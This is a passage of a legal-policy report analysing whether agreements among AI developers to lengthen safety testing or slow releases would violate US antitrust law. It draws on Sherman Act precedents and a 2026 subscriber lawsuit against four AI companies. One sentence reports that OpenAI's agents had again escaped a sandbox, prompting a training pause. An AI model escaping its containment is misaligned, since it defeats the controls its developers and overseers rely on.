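Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids companies to restrain trade by agreement, whether they do it through a contract, a trust or a secret conspiracy. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes or sue to stop them, and private parties who lose money can sue for three times their loss. A plaintiff must prove that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. If there was no agreement, courts don't consider whether safety could justify one. The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay on September 12, 2026 signed nothing, but six days later four subscribers to their companies' products sued, arguing that the companies had agreed anyway.

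### What counts as an agreement

In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that "a meeting of minds" was enough for an agreement under Section 1, so the agreement does not have to be an enforceable contract. A plaintiff can prove the agreement directly, with an email or a recorded call, or ask a jury to infer it from circumstances.

A developer that decides on its own to test every model for eight weeks has made no agreement, even if its customers would rather have the model sooner. Watching its rivals and adjusting to what they do isn't an agreement either. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about a cigarette price war, the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can all keep prices high because each knows the others will respond to a cut. It called this "conscious parallelism" and said it was "not in itself unlawful." One reason for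 the rule is that a judge could hardly order a company to ignore its competitors.

The repeated game in the first section of this report is conscious parallelism applied to testing. If two developers each tested fully for as long as the other did, and never discussed it, they would be cooperating lawfully. Matching a rival's testing is harder than matching its prices, because a petrol station owner can read a rival's price off a sign, but a developer cannot see from outside how long its rival tested a model. It would help if each developer published its own test dates and results. But if they agreed on a shared auditor and penalties, they would have an explicit agreement, and a court would not need to infer one from their conduct.

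Companies can also reach an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for evening showings of the best films, and to keep those films out of double bills. The distributors went along with his demands in several cities, though there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the letter. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, because each distributor had joined in knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

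An open essay resembles that letter because every frontier developer could read it and knew the others could too. But the distributors carried out specific demands, while Amodei didn't propose a specific number of weeks or rate of progress.

### What a plaintiff has to show at the start

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) sets the first requirement an antitrust lawsuit must meet. Telephone customers sued the large regional phone companies, alleging that they had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The customers' main evidence was that none of the companies had tried to compete in the others' regions. They also quoted the chief executive of one company, Qwest, who had said that competing in another company's territory might be a good way to make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right."

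The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand any internal documents. It held that the facts alleged in a complaint, if assumed true, must make an agreement plausible, not just conceivable. The phone companies had an obvious reason to stay in their own territories, because they were used to being monopolists there and expected little profit elsewhere. The Court also worried that the cost of handing over documents would push companies into settling weak cases.

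Plaintiffs who rely on parallel conduct to prove an agreement also need "plus factors," facts that fit an agreement much better than they fit independent decisions. Courts commonly look for a shared motive, private communications between the firms, and conduct that would have hurt each firm unless the others did the same. A sudden, unusual change by several firms at once can also count if they had no apparent independent reason for it.

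The court hearing the subscribers' case must follow the rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against guitar makers who had adopted similar limits on advertised prices and attended the same trade meetings. A large retailer had pressed each maker to adopt the limits, which explained the similarity without any agreement among the makers. On this reasoning, belonging to the Frontier Model Forum would by itself do very little to prove an agreement.

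If developers all lengthened their tests at once, it would be harder to tell whether they had agreed to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, full testing looks like a sacrifice that makes sense only if the others have promised to make it too. But a company might also test for longer without an agreement, because it fears an accident or expects its rivals to retaliate if it doesn't. A scare such as the July hack of Hugging Face could also lead several companies to slow down independently.

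### An offer that nobody accepts

If one company invites another to collude and the other refuses or stays silent, they have not made an agreement and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. In 1982, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called the chief executive of Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20%. Braniff's chief executive recorded the call and did not accept. The Justice Department therefore had to sue for attempted monopolization under Section 2, which requires the companies to be large enough to dominate their market.

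The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition." It has long treated an invitation to collude as one, whether or not the rival accepts. Its best-known case about a public invitation involved Valassis, one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. On a call with stock analysts in 2004, Valassis's chief executive described how the company would end its price war with the other publisher, News America. He gave the minimum price Valassis would quote to News America's customers and warned that Valassis would return to the price war if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC considered this far more detail than analysts needed. It didn't allege that News America had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006 by agreeing not to invite collusion again.

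Cases over an unaccepted invitation to agree usually end in an order about future conduct, with no fine. Customers also cannot sue under Section 5, so such an invitation costs a company much less than a completed agreement.

### Three statements about testing

Suppose Alder, one of the invented developers from the eight-week agreement, announces that it will test for eight weeks. This is an independent decision and therefore lawful. Birch is also free to read the announcement and do the same. That could change if Alder had agreed on the eight weeks with Birch beforehand, because the announcement would then be evidence of a private deal.

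A public statement that "we will if our rivals do" is riskier. In October 2008, the chief executive of AirTran told analysts that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because its biggest competitor in Atlanta didn't charge for one. That competitor, Delta, announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within a week. Passengers sued both airlines. A judge let the case proceed in 2010, but the airlines won before trial in 2017, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 2018, about nine years after the passengers sued. Delta had its own reasons for the fee, including its merger with an airline that already charged one.

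Alder could lower its risk by addressing the government instead of Birch, and by leaving out details that only a rival could use. Anthropic's conditional offer in June to slow down used vaguer terms than Valassis did. But vague terms give rivals less assurance, so making a conditional promise legally safer also makes it less useful.

Alder and Birch might each announce that it will test for eight weeks if the other does. In ordinary contract law, two offers that cross in the post generally don't make a contract, because neither party has accepted the other's offer. But Section 1 doesn't require a contract. If both companies began eight-week tests the following month, a jury could reasonably conclude that each had relied on the other's promise.

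If Birch replies "we accept," Alder and Birch probably have an agreement, even though the exchange was public and Alder could never enforce it. The Supreme Court has held that a Section 1 conspiracy is complete once the parties agree, even if they have done nothing to carry it out. It may still be unclear what Birch accepted. An executive who writes "I agree" under an essay may be promising to do what it proposes, or may only be agreeing with its argument.

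### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to those services.

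*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plaintiffs' argument. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies made a horizontal agreement, one between direct competitors, to slow the improvement of their products. On this theory, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' endorsements were the acceptance. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They rely entirely on named executives' public statements and on press reports, and cite no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses.

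The plaintiffs allege that the coordination largely took place on September 12 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) but began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). An earlier start would help them, because it is easier to believe that four rivals reached an understanding over a summer than in nine hours on social media.

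The companies' comments about an antitrust waiver are central to the case. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman then declined to wait for one, and Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had already begun talks with its rivals. Stan explains that the plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

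This is weaker than it sounds. A company that asks for permission may simply be unsure of the law, or may be planning to wait for the answer. The two statements also came from different people, and Altman wanted to begin "the work of providing this confidence" in safety, which need not include slowing down. Courts have not been persuaded by stronger evidence of a guilty conscience. In a 2015 case about the price of text messages, a T-Mobile executive had called his own company's price increase collusive in an email. The appeals court still found no sign that T-Mobile had agreed on the increase with anyone.

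The plaintiffs claim that subscribers get less for their money because the products will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They do not argue that the companies' fears about safety are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they also do not object to the companies' lobbying for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to powerful companies governing AI safety through private agreements, and warned that AI "could kill us all" if they did.

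### Did the companies agree to anything?

The companies will probably argue first that there was no agreement. Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate in the future, with government help, and his rivals welcomed the idea. Nobody specified a rate of progress, a duration or a model to hold back. Each company also had its own reasons for caution. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a sandbox again. OpenAI would not have needed a deal with Anthropic to do that.

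The plaintiffs can answer that a conspiracy may leave the details for later, and that *Interstate Circuit* requires only an invitation and rivals who knowingly join in. They can also cite plenty of statements, including a defendant's own account of private talks with its competitors. The phone customers in *Twombly* had no such account and hardly any statements, but they could show years of parallel behavior. The AI subscribers cannot, because they sued before anyone could have observed a joint slowdown.

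The closest precedent may be one that favors plaintiffs. In 2015, passengers sued four U.S. airlines, alleging that they had agreed to limit the number of seats they flew. Much of the evidence was executives' public praise for "capacity discipline." A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016, and American and Southwest later settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But the passengers could also point to actual limits on seats, and the executives had spoken about capacity over several years.

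On the public evidence, the claim against SpaceXAI is the weakest. Lehane named Anthropic and Google as OpenAI's partners in the talks, so Musk's endorsement is the main link between his company and the others. The claims against the other three depend heavily on whether they discussed the pace of development or only how to test models and share warnings.

All four companies signed the White House accord on September 29 (SpaceXAI through its parent, SpaceX). The signed document makes it easier to prove an agreement of some kind, but its known terms don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies used their regular meetings under the accord to agree on something beyond those terms.

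### Has any subscriber lost money?

Even if there was an agreement, a private plaintiff can collect damages only for an injury to "business or property." The companies can point out that the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, when their subscriptions cost the same as before and the models worked just as well. To calculate a loss, an expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the alleged deal.

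Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal delays a better model by two months and that the model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. Each subscriber loses $10, which the court would triple to $30, or $300 million for a class of 10 million people. If the delay is only three days, each loses 50 cents and the tripled total is $15 million. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's training delay shows a similar gap between the length of a delay and its effect on capabilities. So even if plaintiffs prove a slowdown, experts might disagree widely about the damages.

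The plaintiffs have a better chance of winning the injunction, because they need to show only a threatened loss. They can also readily argue that subscribers are harmed if a product's makers agree to improve it more slowly. The danger for the companies is that each member of a conspiracy is liable for all of the damage and cannot make the others contribute, so a defendant that played a small part may prefer to settle early.

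### Protection for asking the government

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would harm their rivals. In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against long-distance trucking. The doctrine would protect the July petition, Amodei's call for a waiver and any joint lobbying for a mandatory testing period.

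The subscribers seem to have prepared for this defense by accepting that the companies may ask for regulation. They object that the companies allegedly agreed to slow down before the government had answered. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They were free to lobby together for higher fees, but the Court held that the boycott itself violated antitrust law. Developers that jointly withheld their models until Congress passed a safety law would have the same problem.

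*Noerr-Pennington* also gives little protection to private standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. Many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the association as a government. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also be private. The companies could not count on immunity for what they agree there just because they hope regulators will adopt it.

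In *Pennington*, the Court allowed judges to admit protected lobbying as evidence if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. A jury could therefore hear that Amodei asked for a waiver, although it could not hold Anthropic liable for asking.

### Where the case stands

There is no known ruling in *Buist* as of early December 2026, and none of the companies had commented when Huamani reported on the lawsuit. The judge will probably have to decide first whether the complaint meets the *Twombly* standard. If it doesn't, judges usually let plaintiffs revise it. If it does, the plaintiffs can demand the emails, agendas and release plans that would show what the companies told each other.

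Some of the defendants may try to move the dispute to private arbitration. In a different antitrust case in the same district, ChatGPT subscribers claimed that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. The judge threw out the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported. OpenAI may have a better chance of getting arbitration than Microsoft did, because it has a contract with its subscribers and its consumer terms have included an arbitration clause. OpenAI's clause would not help a company whose own terms lack one.

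## Would a court condemn an agreement made for safety?

If a plaintiff proves that rival developers agreed on how long to test their models, a court still has to decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrained competition. The developers would argue that they were trying to prevent a disaster, but US courts have given such arguments little weight. Under Section 1, they judge an agreement's effect on competition and leave it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous.

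### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, a full inquiry into how an agreement affects its market. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can then explain how it helps competition. If the court accepts their explanation, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

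Under the per se rule, courts presume that an agreement between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output is harmful, and they condemn it without considering its purpose or any other justification. This saves judges a lot of work, but they will sometimes condemn an agreement that did no harm.

In between, a judge can take a "quick look" at agreements that anyone with a basic understanding of economics could recognize as bad for customers. The judge presumes harm without a long study of the market, but lets the defendants try to justify what they did.

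The choice of rule could decide a case about a safety agreement, because under the per se rule developers could not justify the agreement with their evidence that short tests are dangerous.

### Why a delay looks like an output restriction

Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers in the eight-week agreement, would each keep a finished model off the market during the audit period. A plaintiff would call this an output restriction and cite the U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of the University of Oklahoma*. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could televise, both in total and for each college. When a group of colleges with strong teams negotiated their own deal with NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline any that took part.

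The Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits under the per se rule. It made an exception for the NCAA because colleges cannot play football against each other unless they agree on the size of the field and many other things. The Court applied the rule of reason instead and still ruled against the NCAA.

Developers could cite part of the opinion in their favor. The Court accepted that college football owed some of its character to rules that colleges could preserve only by mutual agreement, such as requiring players to attend class. A college that adopted these rules alone might soon be unable to compete. Developers give almost the same reason for wanting an agreement on testing. But a football game is a joint product, unlike rival chatbots. Developers already sell their models without any agreement, so a court could easily conclude that they don't need one.

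Developers might also argue that AI safety agreements are too new for judges to presume anything about them. Felstead lists a lack of judicial experience among the reasons courts may decline to apply the per se rule. But the Court wrote that inexperience was not why it declined to apply that rule to the NCAA. It also wrote that limits on price or output are generally suspect enough to condemn without studying the industry, and that good motives do not save an anticompetitive practice.

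### The engineers who refused to bid

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defense outright in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics, adopted in 1964, forbade members to give a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and only then discuss the fee. If the client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

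When the Justice Department sued in 1972, the society replied that competitive bidding endangered the public. It argued that good design takes time and money, so engineers who had to offer the lowest price would cut corners and produce some unsafe designs. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, notes that this closely resembles the argument for agreements not to race in AI. The engineers feared that competing on price would lead to careless work, as AI developers fear that competing on speed will.

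The trial judge never decided whether bidding led to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court agreed that no such finding was needed. The Court reasoned that Congress, in passing the Sherman Act, had already decided that competition would ultimately bring better goods as well as lower prices. Customers who were free to choose among offers could expect safety to improve too. Judges may therefore examine whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for a particular industry. The society's defense even counted against it, because the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up.

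The Court called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the law.

The society had also argued that its rule affected only the timing of competition, since clients could still bargain over the fee later. The Court replied that bargaining with one engineer is no substitute for having several compete for the job. Developers could make a stronger version of this argument, because after an eight-week wait all their models would be on sale and customers could compare them freely. But customers would have gone eight weeks without a better model, which is a long time in this market.

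The Court did leave some room for safety rules. It accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and it let the society propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, it mentioned that lower courts had upheld marketing restraints that protected the public, provided they had no anticompetitive effect. It cited *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had restricted a dealer's sales to the general public. But that case involved a manufacturer and its dealer, and courts are much more suspicious of restraints between rivals.

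Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the engineers' rule was illegal but worried that the majority had left professions too little "elbowroom." He gave the example of a medical association's minimum standards of competence, which may reduce the number of doctors but can be important to the profession. A minimum standard of testing for AI developers would be similar, but only one other justice joined Blackmun's opinion.

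Developers could also point out that they would still compete on price, and that their agreement would cover only the most capable models, whereas the engineers banned bids on every project, however simple. These differences might persuade a judge to give the agreement a fuller hearing, but to win that hearing, developers would still have to explain how the agreement helps competition.

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which college athletes challenged NCAA rules limiting education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The NCAA asked for lenient treatment, arguing in part that it served social goals unrelated to business. All nine justices refused, citing the engineers' case, and suggested that the NCAA take such arguments to Congress. The rest of the decision is somewhat more favorable to developers, because the Court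 applied the rule of reason and wrote that defendants need not choose the least restrictive means of reaching a legitimate goal.

### Safety as part of what customers buy

Developers would do better to present safety as a benefit to their customers. Courts consider product quality under the rule of reason, and safety is part of quality. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is, so a developer that tests for two months may not be able to charge more than one that tests for three days. If every developer ran the same tests and told buyers the results, buyers could more easily reward careful work.

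The Supreme Court was receptive to a similar argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). A dentists' association had restricted its members' advertising of low prices. The Court thought that because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work, restrictions on misleading advertising might help competition. It therefore required a fuller analysis than a "quick look", and the association eventually won.

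Other dentists had lost in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). They had agreed not to send insurers X-rays for checking whether treatments were necessary, and they argued that this protected the quality of care. Two antitrust scholars quoted by O'Keefe explain that the Court rejected this defense in principle because the defense relied on the assumption that informed customers would choose badly.

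Developers that agreed to publish their test results in a common format would help customers choose among models. But an agreement to sell nothing until the tests were complete would stop customers from buying a less tested model, even if they wanted one. A plaintiff could argue that a safety label would inform buyers just as well and leave them that choice. The developers could reply that an unsafe model may harm people other than its buyer.

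### Harm to people outside the market

That reply is probably the best policy argument for longer testing, but it is a weak legal one. O'Keefe concludes from *California Dental* that the benefits of an agreement must go to consumers, so the risk to the wider public does not count as the relevant market failure. He adds that a market failure does not generally excuse an anticompetitive agreement. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that dress manufacturers had acted illegally by jointly boycotting shops that sold copies of their designs, even though copying was a real problem for the manufacturers.

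Suppose an agreement to run longer tests costs customers $400 million a year in delayed products and prevents an expected $2 billion in harm, of which $300 million would have fallen on customers and $1.7 billion on everyone else. The public as a whole gains $1.6 billion, but a judge who counts only the effects on customers would find a $100 million loss. These figures are hypothetical, and the totals are rarely this clear in real cases, but they show how a court could condemn an agreement that did far more good than harm.

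Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward pauses that follow a failed test. But he thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for engineering, where mistakes can also kill people who aren't customers.

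Judges might also doubt the danger. Singh accuses AI companies of a history of "crying wolf" and recalls that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as potentially too dangerous, but the feared large-scale harms did not appear. Developers have much better evidence now, such as the July hack of Hugging Face. But they could use it only if the court had already decided to hear their justification.

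### Safety standards

A common testing standard is a more familiar kind of agreement. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the case about the steel-pipe makers who packed a vote on a fire-safety code, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that every product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. But it thought safety standards could greatly benefit competition if they were based on objective expert judgment and set through a procedure that kept out commercial bias. It noted that most lower courts had therefore reviewed such standards under the rule of reason. These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts, but judges would probably take them seriously.

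Much would therefore depend on who writes the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court also warned that an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to guard against such bias. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voted on the minimum themselves, they could pick tests that their own models pass easily or that a startup cannot afford. Letting outside evaluators set the minimum and publishing their reasons would be safer.

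Bias in a safety standard can also be expensive. The jury in the pipe case awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after tripling, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court that heard the case before the Supreme Court did.

A published testing standard is also easier to defend than a promise to follow it. If each developer decides for itself whether to comply, customers can still buy a model that falls short of the standard. If all the developers promise never to sell such a model, the standard works much like a joint pause. *Allied Tube* therefore gives good support to an agreement on how to test, but only partial support to an agreement not to release models that fall short.

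### Rules for engineers instead of companies

O'Keefe considers a way around companies altogether. A professional society of AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe AI, much as medical associations forbid unscientific treatments. He starts from a footnote in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). The Supreme Court had struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers, but wrote that the public service aspect of a profession might sometimes require different treatment. From this and later cases, O'Keefe concludes that a professional rule could qualify for the rule of reason if it meets three conditions:

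- A professional body issues it.
- It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
- It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

Engineering societies already have ethics rules that protect public safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which lost a 1978 antitrust case over its ban on competitive bidding, has an ethics board that interprets its rules. The board decided in one case that an engineer may not remove emergency exit lights from a building plan to save money, and in another that an engineer may not write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering ethics rule other than the bidding case.

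In the case of testing, an engineer would refuse to approve a release until certain tests were complete, and the society could expel an engineer who approved it early. Expulsion would mean little at present, because nobody needs a license to build a frontier model. Sharma (2025) proposes to change that by licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, who would collaborate on technical and ethical standards and police themselves.

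O'Keefe also suggests that the engineers would arguably have no financial interest in the rule, which would make a court less suspicious. But many AI engineers own shares in their employers, so they could profit if the rule slowed a rival. A rule that required eight weeks of testing would also delay every model, which makes it more like a limit on output than like a ban on one defective product. A judge would be even more skeptical if executives had set up the society to do what their companies could not.

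Even if the idea worked, the engineers would get only a fuller hearing, and O'Keefe does not predict that they would win it. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, an appeals court ruled in 1983 that a medical ethics rule deserved such a hearing, under the rule of reason. Doctors had interpreted the rule as forbidding them to associate professionally with chiropractors. The association still lost, and the appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

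### Two groups of carmakers that held back cleaner technology

Judges and regulators have reason to be wary when rivals cooperate for the public good. In the 1960s, the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the department alleged that the companies had worked together from as far back as 1953 to hinder and delay the devices.

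In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government alleged that carmakers had agreed to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls. Under one alleged term, they would install new equipment only on a jointly agreed date, so no company could embarrass the others by being first.

The carmakers settled that October after eight months of negotiation, without a trial or an admission of guilt, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the consent decree prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. AI developers might find similar restrictions painful, since they would affect much of what the Frontier Model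 Forum does. Thirteen years after the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California was still revising the decree in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

The carmakers still faced private lawsuits after settling with the government. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they argued that the decree had already stopped the conduct in question. The judge replied that the law also lets private parties seek an injunction against threatened loss or damage.

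The European Commission proved a more recent case with help from one of the participants. AdBlue is a urea solution that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more of it can clean its exhaust better, but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen Group held frequent technical meetings on the technology between June 2009 and October 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and so assured one another that none of them would try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

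The Commission fined the companies €875,189,000 in July 2021. Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, called it a case of "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong," as quoted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. According to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, the Commission had never before treated collusion on limiting technical development as a cartel, and it reduced the fines by 20% because the question was new.

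Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) lists several kinds of cooperation among the carmakers that the Commission accepted: a standard filler neck for the tanks, discussions of quality standards for AdBlue, and joint development of a software platform for dosing it. AI developers could similarly build tests together without agreeing how much testing any of them will do. An American court would not have to follow the Commission, but US law draws a similar line between developing tools together and agreeing to limit competition.

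### A minimum instead of a maximum

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen limited how well they would protect the public, and so gave up competing over safety. A non-undercutting agreement would set a minimum, and each developer would remain free to test for longer and advertise that it does. This would be better for the public, and it would help in court because developers could show that they still compete over safety.

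But the developers would be giving up competition over speed. A customer who wants the newest model at once, tested or not, could no longer get it from any of them. The agreement can also discourage testing beyond the minimum. If Alder learned from the auditor that neither Birch nor Cedar planned to test for more than eight weeks, it would have less reason to do so itself. The agreement should therefore say that members may exceed the minimum and that they should keep their testing plans secret from one another.

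How much a minimum testing period delays products depends on how developers build them. Suppose developers now test each model for three weeks and agree to test for eight. If they work on the next model during testing, customers get as many new models a year as before, each five weeks later. If they need each finished model to help build the next one and aren't allowed to use it until testing ends, the delays add up, and the fourth model arrives 20 weeks late.

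Developers could more easily defend the single five-week shift as a side effect of better testing than the growing delay, which looks like an agreement to slow the industry down. They could avoid the growing delay by allowing internal use during the tests, but Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait because using an untested model for research has its own risks.

The same reasoning favors requiring a list of tests over requiring a wait of a fixed number of weeks. With a list, a developer that finds a way to run the tests in half the time can release its model sooner, so the developers still compete over speed. A fixed wait removes the incentive to test faster. It is also harder to explain as a safety measure once the tests are done and the developers are only waiting for the period to end.

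### Which agreements carry the most risk?

Felstead grades several forms of cooperation by how likely they are to violate Section 1. The table follows his grades, except for the common standard, which he does not grade. Its place in the table is inferred from *Allied Tube*.

| Form | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer decides alone to test longer or to pause | Very low | There is no agreement |
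| Developers pause because a law requires it | Very low | They are obeying the law |
| Developers test each other's models or share incident reports | Low | A court would probably uphold it under the rule of reason, unless they also share release dates or prices |
| Developers write a common standard, which each may ignore | Low to moderate | It depends on how independent the experts are |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, which can pause all of them | Moderate to high | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
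| Developers contract with each other to pause or delay releases | High | A court may see an output restriction and apply the per se rule |
| Developers set a minimum price for their safest models or divide up the market | Very high | Courts condemn both per se |

Developers might have respectable reasons for making the kind of agreement in the last row, but those reasons would not help them in court. For example, they could agree to charge a minimum price to fund safety research, or decide that one of them will serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

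OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it moves up the scale as OpenAI carries it out. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help. The two companies would then have an agreement under which OpenAI leaves the market.

The eight-week agreement combines the last form of auditing with a direct contract, so it falls near the high end. Felstead thinks developers could plausibly argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests are objective and leave it no discretion. Most of the agreement's tests could meet that description. But it would be hard to defend the clause that lets the panel cut the wait to five weeks when an outsider releases an equally capable model. A competitor's launch doesn't change how dangerous Alder's model is, so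 a plaintiff would cite the clause as proof that the members were managing competition.

### The better the agreement, the better the evidence

Felstead warns that the terms that make coordinated pausing work also prove the agreement. The same applies to the eight-week agreement. The phone customers in *Twombly* had to infer an agreement from what the companies had not done, but a plaintiff suing Alder, Birch and Cedar could attach the contract to the complaint, along with the auditor's records and the ruling that cost Cedar $1.05 billion.

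Penalties may also influence how a judge sees the agreement. In *Board of Regents*, the trial judge said the NCAA controlled televised football as a "classic cartel," noting that it limited its members' production and could punish those that exceeded their quotas. A judge could easily describe Cedar's deposit in the same words.

Hiding the terms would not solve the developers' problem, because secrecy suggests that they knew they were doing something wrong. A detailed written agreement at least records what the members did not agree on, such as prices and customers. That could help them under the rule of reason, but not under the per se rule.

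### What the companies could lose

Private plaintiffs who win can get triple damages, their attorneys' fees, and an order against future violations. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, the threat of triple damages and the cost of defending such suits are often a far greater deterrent than criminal sanctions. Subscribers with small losses can combine their claims in a class action. Companies that build their own products on a developer's models could have much larger claims.

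State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Felstead warns that a federal decision not to challenge an agreement does not bind them. Even if the White House praised a testing agreement, the developers who joined it might therefore still have to defend it against California or Texas.

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, which allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and, for an individual, fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors concentrate on price fixing, bid rigging and market division, which are usually carried out in secret, so executives who had published their agreement and explained its purpose would be unlikely targets. Their lawyers could not rule out prosecution, however, because a court might treat a joint delay like those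 offenses.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million in the AdBlue case because it revealed the cartel, and the US Justice Department also offers leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. A developer that regretted joining a testing agreement could try to escape punishment by reporting the others, which would give the members one more reason to distrust each other.

Many forms of safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit. But according to Felstead, the immediate question for a developer's general counsel is whether the company wants to spend years in litigation to find out.

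## What could competition authorities permit without a new law?

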